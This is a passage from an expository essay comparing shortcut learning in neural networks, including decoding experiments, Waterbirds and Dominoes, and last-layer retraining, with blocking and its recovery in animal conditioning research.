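Hermann and Lampinen then paired the properties so that either one predicted the label perfectly. In one set of pictures, for example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. After training, one property was always much more decodable than the other. In both networks, colour was more decodable than shape, and shape was more decodable than texture. The order had been the same before training.

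Training could make the losing property less decodable than it was in the untrained network. In AlexNet, this happened to shape trained alongside colour, at both the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer. It also happened to texture trained alongside shape, at the last convolutional layer. The design corresponds to overshadowing, since both properties were present from the start, but the drop in decodability shows that training affected the representation and not only the output weights.

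A lack of error can explain only part of this decline. If colour removed all the error, the gradient for shape would be zero and shape would stay at its untrained level, just as the blocked light stays near zero in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. For shape to fall below that level, something has to overwrite it. Training on colour may have changed the weights that happened to pass on shape, and the experiment also used weight decay, which shrinks weights that no gradient maintains. Properties unrelated to the label also faded, and they would have had no training signal even without colour. The gap between shape trained with colour and shape trained alone is a fairer measure of colour's effect on shape.

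The fully connected layers also had only 29 units each, which may have left little capacity to represent a second property. This is probably not the whole explanation, because shape and texture had already faded in the convolutional layer below.

The result changed in further runs, where one property defined the label and a second matched it in only 10% to 90% of pictures, with 10% meaning no relation. Training always enhanced the defining property. It suppressed the second by about the same amount at most match rates, and slightly enhanced it only at 90%. This fits the earlier two-weight network, which ended up ignoring the feature that was sometimes wrong.

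Networks may sometimes learn the harder feature even when it always agrees with the easier one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on digits paired with photographs do learn from the photographs, which earlier work had found they ignored.

### An easy feature against parity

Colours and shapes differ in many ways at once, so Hermann and Lampinen also built a task whose difficulty they could set exactly. Each input was a list of 32 bits. The first half carried an easy feature that a single layer can compute. The second half carried the parity of two bits, also called XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

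No single layer can compute XOR. Suppose the output should be positive only when the bits differ, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b:

1. With both bits off, the output is b, so b must be negative.
2. With one bit on, the output is w₁ + b or w₂ + b, and both must be positive.
3. Adding those two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b, which is positive.
4. But w₁ + w₂ + b is the output with both bits on, which should be negative.

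The network therefore needs a hidden layer that builds the combination. Before training, a decoder could recover the easy feature about 75% of the time but could recover parity no better than chance.

The researchers trained five-layer networks on 256 examples. Parity always agreed with the label in 90% of examples, while the easy feature's agreement ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. They measured the networks' reliance on each feature by randomizing the other at test time.

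When the easy feature was useless, the networks relied on parity, which shows that 256 examples were enough to learn it. As the easy feature became more reliable, the networks shifted towards it too early. At 80% reliability, they already relied on it more than on parity, although parity was right more often. The two features disagree in 26% of examples at that setting, with parity right in 18% and the easy feature in 8%, so an ideal classifier would follow parity whenever they disagree. The networks' preference therefore can't be explained by the easy feature being the better predictor during training, as colour was in the Coloured MNIST experiment.

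Decoding showed the same pattern. The easy feature remained fairly decodable from the last hidden layer even when it was useless, but parity was reliably decodable only when the network used it. A linear decoder might have missed parity encoded nonlinearly, so Hermann and Lampinen also trained decoders with a hidden layer of 64 units on 2,048 examples. These did only slightly better.

A feature can also be faint but still present in a hidden layer. According to *Representation biases*, the hard feature in the four-bit parity experiment described earlier explained only about 5% of the variation in the last hidden layer, while the easy one explained more than 50%, yet the network computed both perfectly. Decoders can find a feature that faint, but in the 2020 experiment they mostly found nothing.

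A decoder could still recover a single input bit with about 80% accuracy, even from the half whose feature was useless. If two bits are each recovered with 80% accuracy and the errors are independent, combining them gives the right parity 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). So the hidden layers kept some information about the individual bits but had not computed their parity.

### How much of the loss comes from missing error?

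In the paired pictures, colour could remove nearly all the error. The parity task is a less clear case, because an easy feature that is wrong in 20% of examples still leaves plenty of error.

Suppose a network has learned only the easy feature, which is right with probability q, and assigns its answer that same probability. Its error is 1 − q on the examples where the feature is right, a fraction q of the total, and q on the rest. The average error is therefore 2q(1 − q), compared with ½ before any learning, so the training signal for an independent second feature has fallen to 4q(1 − q) times its starting value. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derived the same factor for networks that learn one parity in the presence of a simpler one.

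| Reliability of the easy feature | Training signal left for the other |
|---|---|
| 65% | 91% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |

As one would expect from this table, Hermann and Lampinen's networks at 65% learned the easy feature first, then parity, and the easy feature became less decodable as parity became dominant. At 80%, the signal for parity falls by only about a third, which seems too little to keep the network from learning parity.

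Memorisation may account for the rest. An easy feature with 80% reliability gets about 51 of the 256 training examples wrong, and a large network can memorise those 51. Once it has memorised them, it has no remaining error from which to learn parity. Hermann and Lampinen didn't test this explanation, but experiments with more data are consistent with it.

Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on an unlimited supply of new examples, so memorising examples did not help. The harder of two parity features always gave the right label, and the simpler one agreed with it in a set share of examples. The networks learned the harder parity more slowly when the simpler one was more reliable, and training time rose sharply beyond a certain reliability. They still eventually learned the harder parity perfectly, even when the simpler one gave the right label in 99% of examples.

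In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks on tasks where an eight-bit parity with 85% reliability competed with another parity whose size and reliability varied. With at least 80,000 training examples, both plain networks and transformers learned to use the better feature. In another task, five weak features were each right 60% of the time and a sixth was always right. With 8,000 examples, the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the perfect feature once it involved ten or more bits (fourteen when the weak features were simplest), so they must have memorised much of the data.

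More data did not help everywhere, and Paren's transformers often did worse on the six-feature task when every example was new. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers fail to learn some logical functions from noisy inputs, and uses changes to the loss to trace this failure to the transformers' bias towards simple functions.

A hard feature can also be missing when nothing competes with it. Paren trained a transformer on 80,000 examples of an 18-bit parity with no other feature present. After 10,000 steps its accuracy was still at chance, and after 100,000 it was perfect.

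*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the effect of data, one that doesn't involve error. It treats learning as compression, where the total length is the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed for every label the rule leaves uncertain. Each label needs 0.72 bits if the rule is right 80% of the time, and 0.47 bits if it is right 90% of the time. Over 256 examples the better rule saves about 65 bits, so it shortens the total only if it takes less than 65 extra bits to describe. Over 80,000 examples it saves about 20,000 bits. Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features along the path this theory predicts. The benefit of more data therefore can't by itself show that missing error was the cause.

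### Availability and predictive value

Parity was both harder to compute and more reliable, which suggests treating ease of computation and reliability separately. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these availability and predictivity in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use a feature, and predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature alone gives the right label.

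They generated data from two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, and embedded both in an input of 100 values. Multiplying one of the numbers by a constant made that feature more available without changing its predictivity. Because some reliance on a shortcut is often sensible, they measured how much more a trained network relied on it than an ideal classifier would.

When each feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied too heavily on a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear ones, but adding one hidden layer with a standard nonlinearity was enough to produce it.

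The linear result depends on the loss. Hermann and colleagues used squared error and overlapping classes, so there was one best set of weights, and a linear network could cancel any amplification with a smaller weight. In the earlier one-layer example with cross-entropy and perfectly separable data, a feature three times as large contributed nine times as much.

Their theory for very wide networks with one hidden layer gives a simple condition for the bias. Let a be a feature's amplification, and let μ be the distance of each class from the boundary, in units of the feature's spread. The network leans towards the more amplified feature if that feature also has the larger a × μ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. For the network to lean towards an 85% shortcut over a 90% core feature, the shortcut would need only about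 1.24 times the amplification. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and the proof uses several approximations.

The researchers found the same effect in pictures. They trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the shortcut object covered four times as many pixels, the network relied on it too much even though it was less predictive. With the bird pictures, they kept the birds' predictivity at 99% and changed only the pictures' appearance. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey all improved accuracy on birds in the wrong setting. This is good causal evidence that availability matters, but the experiments measured only the networks' answers, so they can't show whether the neglected feature was missing from the hidden layers or present but unused.

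In practice, a shortcut's availability is hard to separate from its correlation with the label. Lim and colleagues measured the availability of shortcuts in trained networks and found that it rose with this correlation. Hermann and colleagues avoided the problem in their artificial data by setting the amplification themselves.

### Given cues and constructed features

A single-layer error-correcting rule behaves differently on Hermann and Lampinen's task if it receives the two features directly as inputs. If the features are coded as +1 and −1, and the easy feature is right 80% of the time and parity 90%, the weights that minimise squared error are 0.28 for the easy feature and 0.67 for parity. The rule therefore ends up following parity whenever the two disagree. An early lead for the easy feature would not last, as with the imperfect shortcut in the two-weight network.

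Amplification corresponds to salience in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues kept two features at the same amplitude but made one harder to extract by passing it through extra random layers before the network received it. The networks relied more on the easier feature. The Rescorla–Wagner rule has no term for this difficulty, because it treats cues as already separated.

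Models of conditioning in psychology have the same gap. Rats can learn that a tone signals food and a light signals food but the two together do not, which is the XOR problem. A model that sums one strength for the tone and one for the light can't represent this, so theorists usually add a third cue that stands for the combination. Mondragon, Alonso and Kokkola (2017), in *Associative Learning Should Go Deep*, question whether models of conditioning can explain such complex phenomena without ad hoc assumptions about representation, and propose using deep networks instead.

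A shortage of error can therefore impair learning more in a deep network than in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The network uses the same error to build a feature and to give it weight, so a feature that receives too little error may never form. A network whose hidden layers never represented parity is more like a rat that could not see the light than like Kamin's rats, which did notice it. A closer animal experiment would use a cue that the animal has to construct, such as a particular combination of tone and light, and introduce it only after a simpler cue already predicts the food.

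## Waterbirds and paired images: retraining the last layer

Hermann and Lampinen's decoders mostly failed to find parity when a network neglected it. Kirichenko and colleagues, working with photographs, could usually recover the neglected feature, and replacing only the last layer often stopped a network from relying on the shortcut. They concluded that the problem lies mainly in how networks weight their features rather than in the features themselves. That seems right for many of their networks, but whether it holds depends heavily on the network's pretraining and on how often the shortcut was wrong.

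### Birds with and without backgrounds

The Waterbirds dataset combines cut-out birds from one collection of photographs with backgrounds from another. The training set has 4,795 pictures, and in 240 of them, or 5%, the background does not match the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues also made versions in which it matched half the time or always. They tested each network on birds with backgrounds and on birds against plain grey. These are the worst-group accuracies:

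| Training pictures | Test with backgrounds | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

In a target-alone test, with birds shown on grey, the network trained on perfectly matched backgrounds scored only 1.5 percentage points below the network trained on birds alone. Judged only by its 38.4%, it would seem to have learned little about birds.

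The last row shows how much a conflict test can exaggerate the effect of a shortcut. A network trained on grey pictures had no background to use as a shortcut, but it still scored only 75.2% when the backgrounds appeared. The unfamiliar scenery must have lowered its accuracy. The network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds is a fairer standard, because its training included the scenery but the scenery did not predict the label. Against that standard, perfect matching lowered accuracy by 53.5 points.

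The target-alone test has a weakness too, because even a small weight on the bird can produce a right answer. The 94% therefore shows that the network learned which birds belong to which class, but not how strongly it learned this. Kamin's suppression ratio was a graded measure, and the closest equivalent here would be the size of the logit for a bird on a grey background.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule also predicts high accuracy on grey backgrounds. Bird and background were both present from the start, as in overshadowing. Two equally salient cues each end up with about half the available strength, which is enough for a correct answer when the bird appears alone. The two features seem to have been about equally easy for these networks to learn. When Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that the background was the label and the bird always matched it, worst-group accuracy was 36.1%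 on ordinary pictures and 92.7% on backgrounds alone. The bird reduced accuracy about as much as the background had in the original task.

### What the network knew before training

The networks in these experiments had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their hidden layers therefore had features that distinguished many birds before training on Waterbirds began, so a lack of error during that training could not have prevented those features from forming. Only the output layer for the two new classes had to be learned from scratch.

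Kirichenko and colleagues measured how much this mattered by fitting a new last layer to networks with different training histories. CelebA is the hair-colour task described earlier, with gender as the shortcut.

| Training of the hidden layers | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |

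On Waterbirds, most of the features the new layer used came from pretraining on ImageNet. Without that pretraining, the result was close to chance. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found an even clearer case in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They used a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. It scored 94.0% when its hidden layers weren't trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% when they were. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of what networks learn.

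The 53.9% may be the result of backgrounds starving the bird features, or a few thousand pictures may be too few for a network to learn about birds from random weights. Training another network from scratch on the grey pictures would help separate the two explanations.

CelebA has many more pictures, and there the hidden layers did learn about hair without any pretraining. But using gender as a shortcut leaves most of the error in place. Dark-haired women make up 44% of the pictures and blond women 14%, so dark hair is the better guess even for women. A network that relied only on gender would get every blond woman wrong, and training on those errors would push it to learn about hair, so we should not expect much starvation here.

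### Digits above, harder images below

A better test needs a shortcut that predicts every label and a network that starts from random weights. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) met both conditions in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using several features that each predicted the label perfectly. They ranked the features by how many straight segments a boundary needs to separate the classes.

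After training, Shah and colleagues randomised some of the features in the test data so that these carried no information about the label. They then measured the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random example of one class higher than a random example of the other. The AUC stayed at 1.00 when they randomised all the complex features, but fell to about 0.5, which is chance, when they randomised the simplest feature, even though the complex features still predicted the label perfectly. They called this extreme simplicity bias and found it in several kinds of network.

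An AUC of 0.5 is stronger evidence of neglect than a failed conflict test. If the simple feature adds or subtracts exactly 5 from the logit and the complex one adds or subtracts 0.1, the network gets every conflict wrong. But with the simple feature randomised, its AUC would be 0.75, because the complex feature would correctly rank a positive example above a negative one whenever the simple feature was the same in both. The complex features in the experiment must therefore have had very little influence, or the simple feature's contribution must have varied enough between examples to hide it.

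Theory supports the finding in simple networks. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues define this bias rigorously and show that networks with one hidden layer have it. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer image network and concludes that it learns the shortcut quickly, while its learning of the core feature barely moves from the starting value by comparison.

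Kirichenko and colleagues examined the hidden layers using Dominoes, the images mentioned earlier that place a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder image. The lower image, which always determines the label, is a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The networks started from random weights and trained for 500 passes through the data.

When the top digit also matched the label every time, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions, in agreement with Shah and colleagues. Decoding gave a more varied picture. The baseline is again the network trained only on the top digits:

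| Bottom image | Network trained on top digits only | Network trained on both halves, always matched |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | About the same as the baseline |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | About the same as the baseline |

Kirichenko and colleagues describe cars and trucks as the exception because the decoder did well on the other two. But coats and dresses are also an exception when compared with the baseline, a network trained only on 0s and 1s. That network represented them just as usefully, so there is no sign that training on the paired images taught a network anything about clothes. With perfect matching, only the results for 7s and 9s clearly show that the network learned about the bottom half.

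### One exception in a hundred

When the top digit was wrong in 1% of the training images, however, decoding accuracy for all three kinds of image was above the baseline and close to that of a network trained on the bottom halves alone. The networks also did much better on the conflict test, and better still with the top half blacked out.

The car and truck images are the best evidence in these experiments that a lack of error caused the weak learning. A network trained on them alone can learn to tell them apart, so the task was not too hard. The architecture and the kinds of image stayed the same, and the main change was that a few images now produced an error that the network could not remove by using the digit.

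This agrees with the earlier calculation for an imperfect blocking cue, in which exceptions shifted the weight to the better feature, though more slowly when they were rarer. Kirichenko and colleagues have another experiment that fits this, in which a small network sorted coloured digits into five classes after only five passes through the data. These are its worst-group accuracies:

| Colour matches the class in | Ordinary training | After retraining the last layer |
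|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained with unrelated colours scored 94.5%. The shortcut still reduced accuracy somewhat with 20% exceptions, presumably because training was so short. Decoding accuracy fell much more slowly than accuracy on the conflict test, but without a baseline network that had never learned the digits, it is hard to say how much of the 77.3% reflects learning.

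### Why the shortcut stays

The earlier calculation, which used squared error, was too optimistic in one respect, because the weight on an imperfect shortcut eventually fell to zero. Qiu and colleagues trained networks with cross-entropy on two parities and found that they kept the simpler one after learning the harder one. The simpler parity faded only when the two agreed in about 60% of examples. When they agreed more often, it remained decodable and its last-layer weights stayed large.

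Their theory explains most of this. Let the core feature contribute c to the logit in favour of the correct label. The shortcut contributes s, positive when it is right and negative when it is wrong. If the shortcut is right with probability λ, the average loss is

λ ln(1 + e^(−c−s)) + (1 − λ) ln(1 + e^(−c+s))

Minimising this over s, with λ at 0.95, gives the following values:

| Core contribution | Best shortcut contribution | Probability of correct label, core alone | Probability of correct label, conflict |
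|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.17 | 73% | 24% |
| 3 | 1.57 | 95% | 81% |
| 6 | 1.48 | 99.8% | 99% |

As the core contribution grows, the shortcut's share of the logit shrinks towards zero, but its contribution levels off at ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or 1.47. Qiu and colleagues give the limit as zero, which is true only of the share. A network in the second row would classify a bird correctly on a grey background and incorrectly on the wrong background, as many Waterbirds networks do. If λ is 0.5, the best value of s is zero, so new data with balanced backgrounds can remove the shortcut.

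### Retraining, step by step

Last-layer retraining makes use of that. Kirichenko and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the ordinary training data.
2. Throw away the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Take a small set of labelled pictures that the network did not train on. Keep every picture from the smallest group and a random selection of the same size from each other group.
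4. Pass these pictures through the frozen layers and record the activity just before the output.
5. Fit a new last layer to that activity, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to exactly zero. The penalty helps because Waterbirds supplies only about 500 balanced pictures for 2,048 hidden features.
6. Repeat the selection and the fit ten times and average the weights.

They tested this on two image datasets and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the first text dataset, a language model classifies whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" act as a shortcut for contradiction. The second, CivilComments, is the toxic-comment task described earlier.

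| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fell because the shortcuts help on typical examples. The worst-group gains are large, especially for a method that needs so little compute. They are about the same as those of group DRO, which trains the entire network to reduce the loss on whichever group is doing worst.

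The hidden layers apparently needed few or no exceptions to learn useful features. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained them without the minority groups, worst-group accuracy before retraining fell to 31.9% on Waterbirds and 8.4% on CivilComments. Retraining the last layer raised it to 89.9% and 66.5%. However, all these networks were pretrained. When networks learned cars and trucks from random weights, exceptions determined whether the hidden layers learned the feature at all.

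Retraining the last layer works better with exceptions that are new to the network. On CelebA, the new layer reached 89.0% with exceptions the hidden layers had not been trained on, but only 80.7% with exceptions from their training set. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, on Waterbirds, hidden activity for minority pictures from the training set differed from the activity for new pictures of the same kind. A last layer fitted to the training pictures therefore transfers less well to new ones.

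### Does ordinary training damage the features?

If a lack of error damages the hidden layers, methods that keep the error high for the exceptions should produce better features. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layer after ordinary training and after group DRO. On Waterbirds, retraining raised the ordinary network from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the group DRO network went from 90.6% to 90.0%, so group DRO had mostly improved the last layer. Across six datasets, no method designed to protect the worst group beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after retraining.

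Two of those datasets, satellite images and chest X-rays, look quite unlike ImageNet, so pretraining is a less convincing explanation for their results. The X-ray result is less informative than it might seem, because the network's original last layer already weighted the features well and retraining hardly helped.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion about networks tested on pictures from an unfamiliar source. They trained networks on several sources, then fitted a new last layer using pictures from the new source as well. This improved on the best existing methods by 10 to 15 points and usually did almost as well as training the whole network on all the sources. ImageNet features alone did worse, so the extra training had improved the features. But these tasks have no single shortcut that accounts for the labels, so they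 test feature quality rather than starvation.

### From decodable to learned

Successful retraining alone does not show that the original network learned the neglected feature during biased training, because the information may have come from random weights, pretraining or the shortcut task.

When the shortcut always matches the label, the training data doesn't show which of the two features is supposed to define the label, but the balanced pictures do. On Waterbirds, though, the balanced pictures weren't enough to teach the network those features. A network trained from scratch on them alone reached a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the existing network. On CelebA the equivalent figure was 77.8%, compared with 85.0% when the hidden layers were trained from random weights on the full biased dataset. The biased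 training had therefore taught those layers something about hair that the balanced pictures alone did not.

The score also depends on how one fits the decoder. With the same frozen CelebA features, Kirichenko and colleagues got scores from 56.1% to 88.3% by changing which pictures they used and how they balanced them. A low decoding score may therefore be due to a poor decoder rather than a missing feature.

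Retraining the last layer resembles Kamin's more sensitive test, in which he paired the light with shock, more than it resembles his test of the light alone. Any rat that can see the light will learn from such pairings, so he needed a comparison group that had never been trained with the light. For Dominoes, the network trained only on the top digits serves the same purpose.

### When retraining fails

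*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) shows that ordinary training can make the hidden layers worse than they were at the start if the core feature is a noisier predictor of the training labels than the shortcut.

Their theory uses a two-layer linear network. The label equals the core feature plus noise with variance a, and the shortcut equals the label plus noise with variance b. The best predictor for the training data puts b/(a + b) of the weight on the core feature and the rest on the shortcut. If a is 0.05 and b is 0.10, the core feature gets two-thirds of the weight. If the variances are reversed, it gets one-third.

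If the network has put both features into a single hidden unit in those proportions, a new last layer can rescale the unit's output but can't separate the two features. At test time the shortcut is only noise, and restoring the core signal to full strength also amplifies that noise. The total error is then 1.5 times the smallest possible if the core feature's share is two-thirds, and three times if it is one-third. The new layer can reduce that last figure somewhat by not fully restoring the signal.

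Ye and colleagues then tested networks pretrained on ImageNet and added noise by changing labels. They compared retraining the last layer after ordinary training with retraining it directly on the pretrained network. On paired digits and photographs, ordinary training raised accuracy by 6.7 points when the photograph was the more reliable feature, but lowered it by 12 points at the most unfavourable noise levels. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points, but lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% of the labels contradicted the bird and 5% contradicted the background.

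Freezing some of the pretrained features before training prevented most of that loss. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at the highest noise level was 92.4% with this method and 87.6% without it. The pretrained features were evidently good enough, and ordinary training had overwritten some of them. Overwriting them was partly a sensible response to the data, because at those noise levels the background predicted the training labels better than the bird did. For Kamin's blocked rats, by contrast, the light predicted shock as reliably as the sound did whenever the light appeared.

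Retraining the last layer also has limits on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new last layer for an ImageNet network on pictures whose textures had been replaced. On images with conflicting cues, the share of answers based on shape rather than texture rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered pictures gave 81.4%. The original hidden layers carried some information about shape, but evidently not enough, or not in a form that a linear layer could easily use.

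### Separate units or mixed ones

In Ye and colleagues' theory, the problem comes from mixing the two features in the same units. But in their parity networks, Qiu and colleagues observed that some hidden units came to depend on the shortcut's bits and others on the core feature's bits. Retraining worked by reducing the last-layer weights on the shortcut units. To look for the same separation in image networks, they fitted one last layer to predict the shortcut and another to predict the core feature. Few units had large weights in both.

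If the features occupy separate units, retraining should work well because a new last layer can keep one and discard the other. Whether features share units also matters for the effects of missing error. Qiu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a unit devoted to the shortcut gets no gradient from the core feature's bits. The core feature then has to form in other units, and a small network may not have enough of them.

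They also found that a network doesn't always learn the shortcut first. A partial solution to a parity task is no better than none, so the network learned the easy parity early and the hard one much later. With staircase functions, where learning a simple part of the rule helps with the next part, the network learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time. The Waterbirds and Dominoes networks behaved more like the parity networks, relying mainly on the shortcut early in training. Their order of learning resembles blocking, but learning on other tasks may resemble overshadowing throughout.

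### Why Hermann and Lampinen found less

The disagreement with Hermann and Lampinen is smaller than it first appears. In their experiments, the paired colours, shapes and textures were perfectly correlated, and the networks started from random weights. The closest Dominoes experiment, which paired cars and trucks with a perfectly reliable digit, gave a similar result. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that networks can suppress features in such cases, but argue that many practical cases are less extreme.

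Exceptions explain only part of the difference. Hermann and Lampinen's networks still neglected parity when the easy feature was wrong in 20% of examples, whereas 1% was enough for the networks trained on Dominoes to learn the harder feature. This could be because the parity networks memorised the exceptions, as suggested earlier. Exceptions probably help most when the network can learn the harder feature more easily than it can memorise the exceptions.

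Weight decay may also contribute. On CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards. This would make sense if weight decay erodes features that training no longer maintains, as it may have done to shape and texture in Hermann and Lampinen's networks. But some weight decay improved the features learned from satellite images.

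## Recovering a blocked cue in animals

Last-layer retraining gives a network new labelled examples of the feature it neglected. Psychologists wanted to know whether blocked rats had learned about the light without showing it, so they had to bring out fear of the light without pairing it with shock again. They tried presenting the blocking cue without shock, reminding the rats of their training, and waiting.

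None of these should work if the Rescorla–Wagner rule is right. Under that rule, the light's associative strength is close to zero after blocking and can change only on trials where the light appears.

### Extinguishing the blocking cue

Extinction means presenting a cue without its outcome until the animal stops responding to it. Kamin extinguished the noise after his compound trials and found no fear of the light. Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller (1999), in *Recovery from blocking achieved by extinguishing the blocking CS*, gave rats far more extinction and found some fear of the blocked cue. They measured fear by how much a cue interrupted the rats' licking for water.

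Researchers compared Kamin's two-phase design with a single-phase version, which mixed trials of the blocking cue alone with compound trials. After 200 presentations of the blocking cue without shock, single-phase blocking was weaker but two-phase blocking was unchanged. After 800 presentations, two-phase blocking weakened too. In a further experiment, only the target cue that had accompanied the extinguished cue recovered. This makes it unlikely that the long treatment had just made the rats more fearful of everything.

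The need for 800 presentations is odd, because Kamin prevented blocking in rats by extinguishing the noise with only 12 presentations without shock before the compound phase. The comparison is rough, because his cues lasted three minutes and his rats had less training to undo. Still, it suggests that the noise mattered more during the compound trials than at the test.

### The comparator hypothesis

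The psychologist Ralph Miller and his colleagues take the opposite view. According to their comparator hypothesis, the rat learns about the light normally, and blocking happens when the experimenter tests it:

1. During the compound trials, the rat links the light with the shock, the noise with the shock, and the light with the noise.
2. At the test, the light brings the shock to mind directly, through its own link.
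3. The light also brings the noise to mind, and the noise brings the shock to mind. The strength of this indirect route is the product of the light–noise link and the noise–shock link.
4. The rat compares the two. It shows fear if the direct route is the stronger and little or none if the indirect route is as strong.

Suppose, for illustration, that the comparison is a subtraction and that the light's links with the shock and the noise are both 0.8:

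| Treatment | Noise–shock link | Indirect route | Fear of the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise first, then compound | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Compound only | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Noise first, then compound, then noise extinguished | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The direct link is 0.8 in every row. Extinguishing the noise brings out the fear by weakening the noise–shock link. It should also weaken the light–noise link, since the noise now appears without the light, and that would increase the fear further.

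The second row shows overshadowing, which the hypothesis explains in the same way. Denniston, Savastano and colleagues (2003) tested whether an overshadowed cue could block learning about a new cue, as a well-learned cue can. It could do so only after they extinguished the cue that had overshadowed it. They found the same pattern in second-order conditioning, where an animal learns to respond to a new cue because it precedes a cue already linked with the outcome. Extinction therefore changed more than the rats' immediate reaction to the overshadowed cue. But these results would also follow if extinction had strengthened that cue's link with the outcome, so they can't show that the link was strong before extinction.

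Overexpectation gives a clearer case, because the link between cue and outcome definitely formed. An experimenter first pairs two cues separately with the same outcome, then presents them together with it. Two cues with a strength of 1 each predict twice the outcome that arrives, so the Rescorla–Wagner rule lowers both to 0.5, and animals do respond less to each one. *Recovery from the overexpectation effect* (Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller, 2001) reported that extinguishing one of the cues restored responding to the other. The Rescorla–Wagner rule does not predict this recovery, because under it the lost strength is gone and a cue's strength changes only when that cue is present.

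### Reminders and delays

A brief reminder gives the rat less opportunity to learn something new than extinction does, because extinction takes many trials and the rat could learn from any of them. In *Blocking as a retrieval failure* (1982), Balaz, Gutsin and colleagues reminded blocked rats with the shock, the blocked light or the training apparatus. They concluded that the rats had formed associations with the light during the compound trials, and that blocking was at least partly due to a failure to retrieve them.

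In the control groups, reminders tended to reduce the evidence of conditioning to the light, which would be unexpected if reminders, particularly shocks, made rats more afraid in general. Using the light as the reminder is also a useful check, because presenting it without shock should, if anything, weaken fear of it.

Pineño, Urushihara and Miller (2005), in *Spontaneous recovery from forward and backward blocking*, found strong blocking when they tested rats soon after training and weaker blocking after a delay with no new trials. In a second experiment, the state of the blocking cue after the delay could not account for this recovery, which is evidence against the idea that the rats had partly forgotten that cue's link with the outcome. A third experiment suggested that the target cue had become less able to remind the rats of the blocking cue.

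In the comparator hypothesis, that would be a weakening of the light–noise link. But the original version doesn't explain why this link should fade with time while the light–shock link survives. Pineño and colleagues concluded that no existing model explained their results and proposed a modified comparator hypothesis.

The delay experiments seem to be the best evidence that blocked rats store something about the target cue that their behavior does not show. How much they store is less clear. Kamin's sensitive test had already shown that blocked rats learn a little on the first compound trial, and a partial recovery might reveal only that small amount of learning. Recovery would have to raise fear to the level of the unblocked controls to imply that blocking leaves learning intact, as the comparator hypothesis holds.

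### Learning about a cue that is absent

Other theorists accepted that extinction can restore responding but kept the idea that blocking is a failure to learn. They proposed that an animal can learn about an absent cue if something brings that cue to mind.

In 1994, Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman made a small change to the Rescorla–Wagner rule. They made α negative, instead of zero, for a cue that is absent while the cue it was trained with is present. When the noise comes on without a shock, the error is negative. Multiplying it by the light's negative α gives a positive change, so the light becomes a stronger predictor of shock even though the trial contains neither light nor shock.

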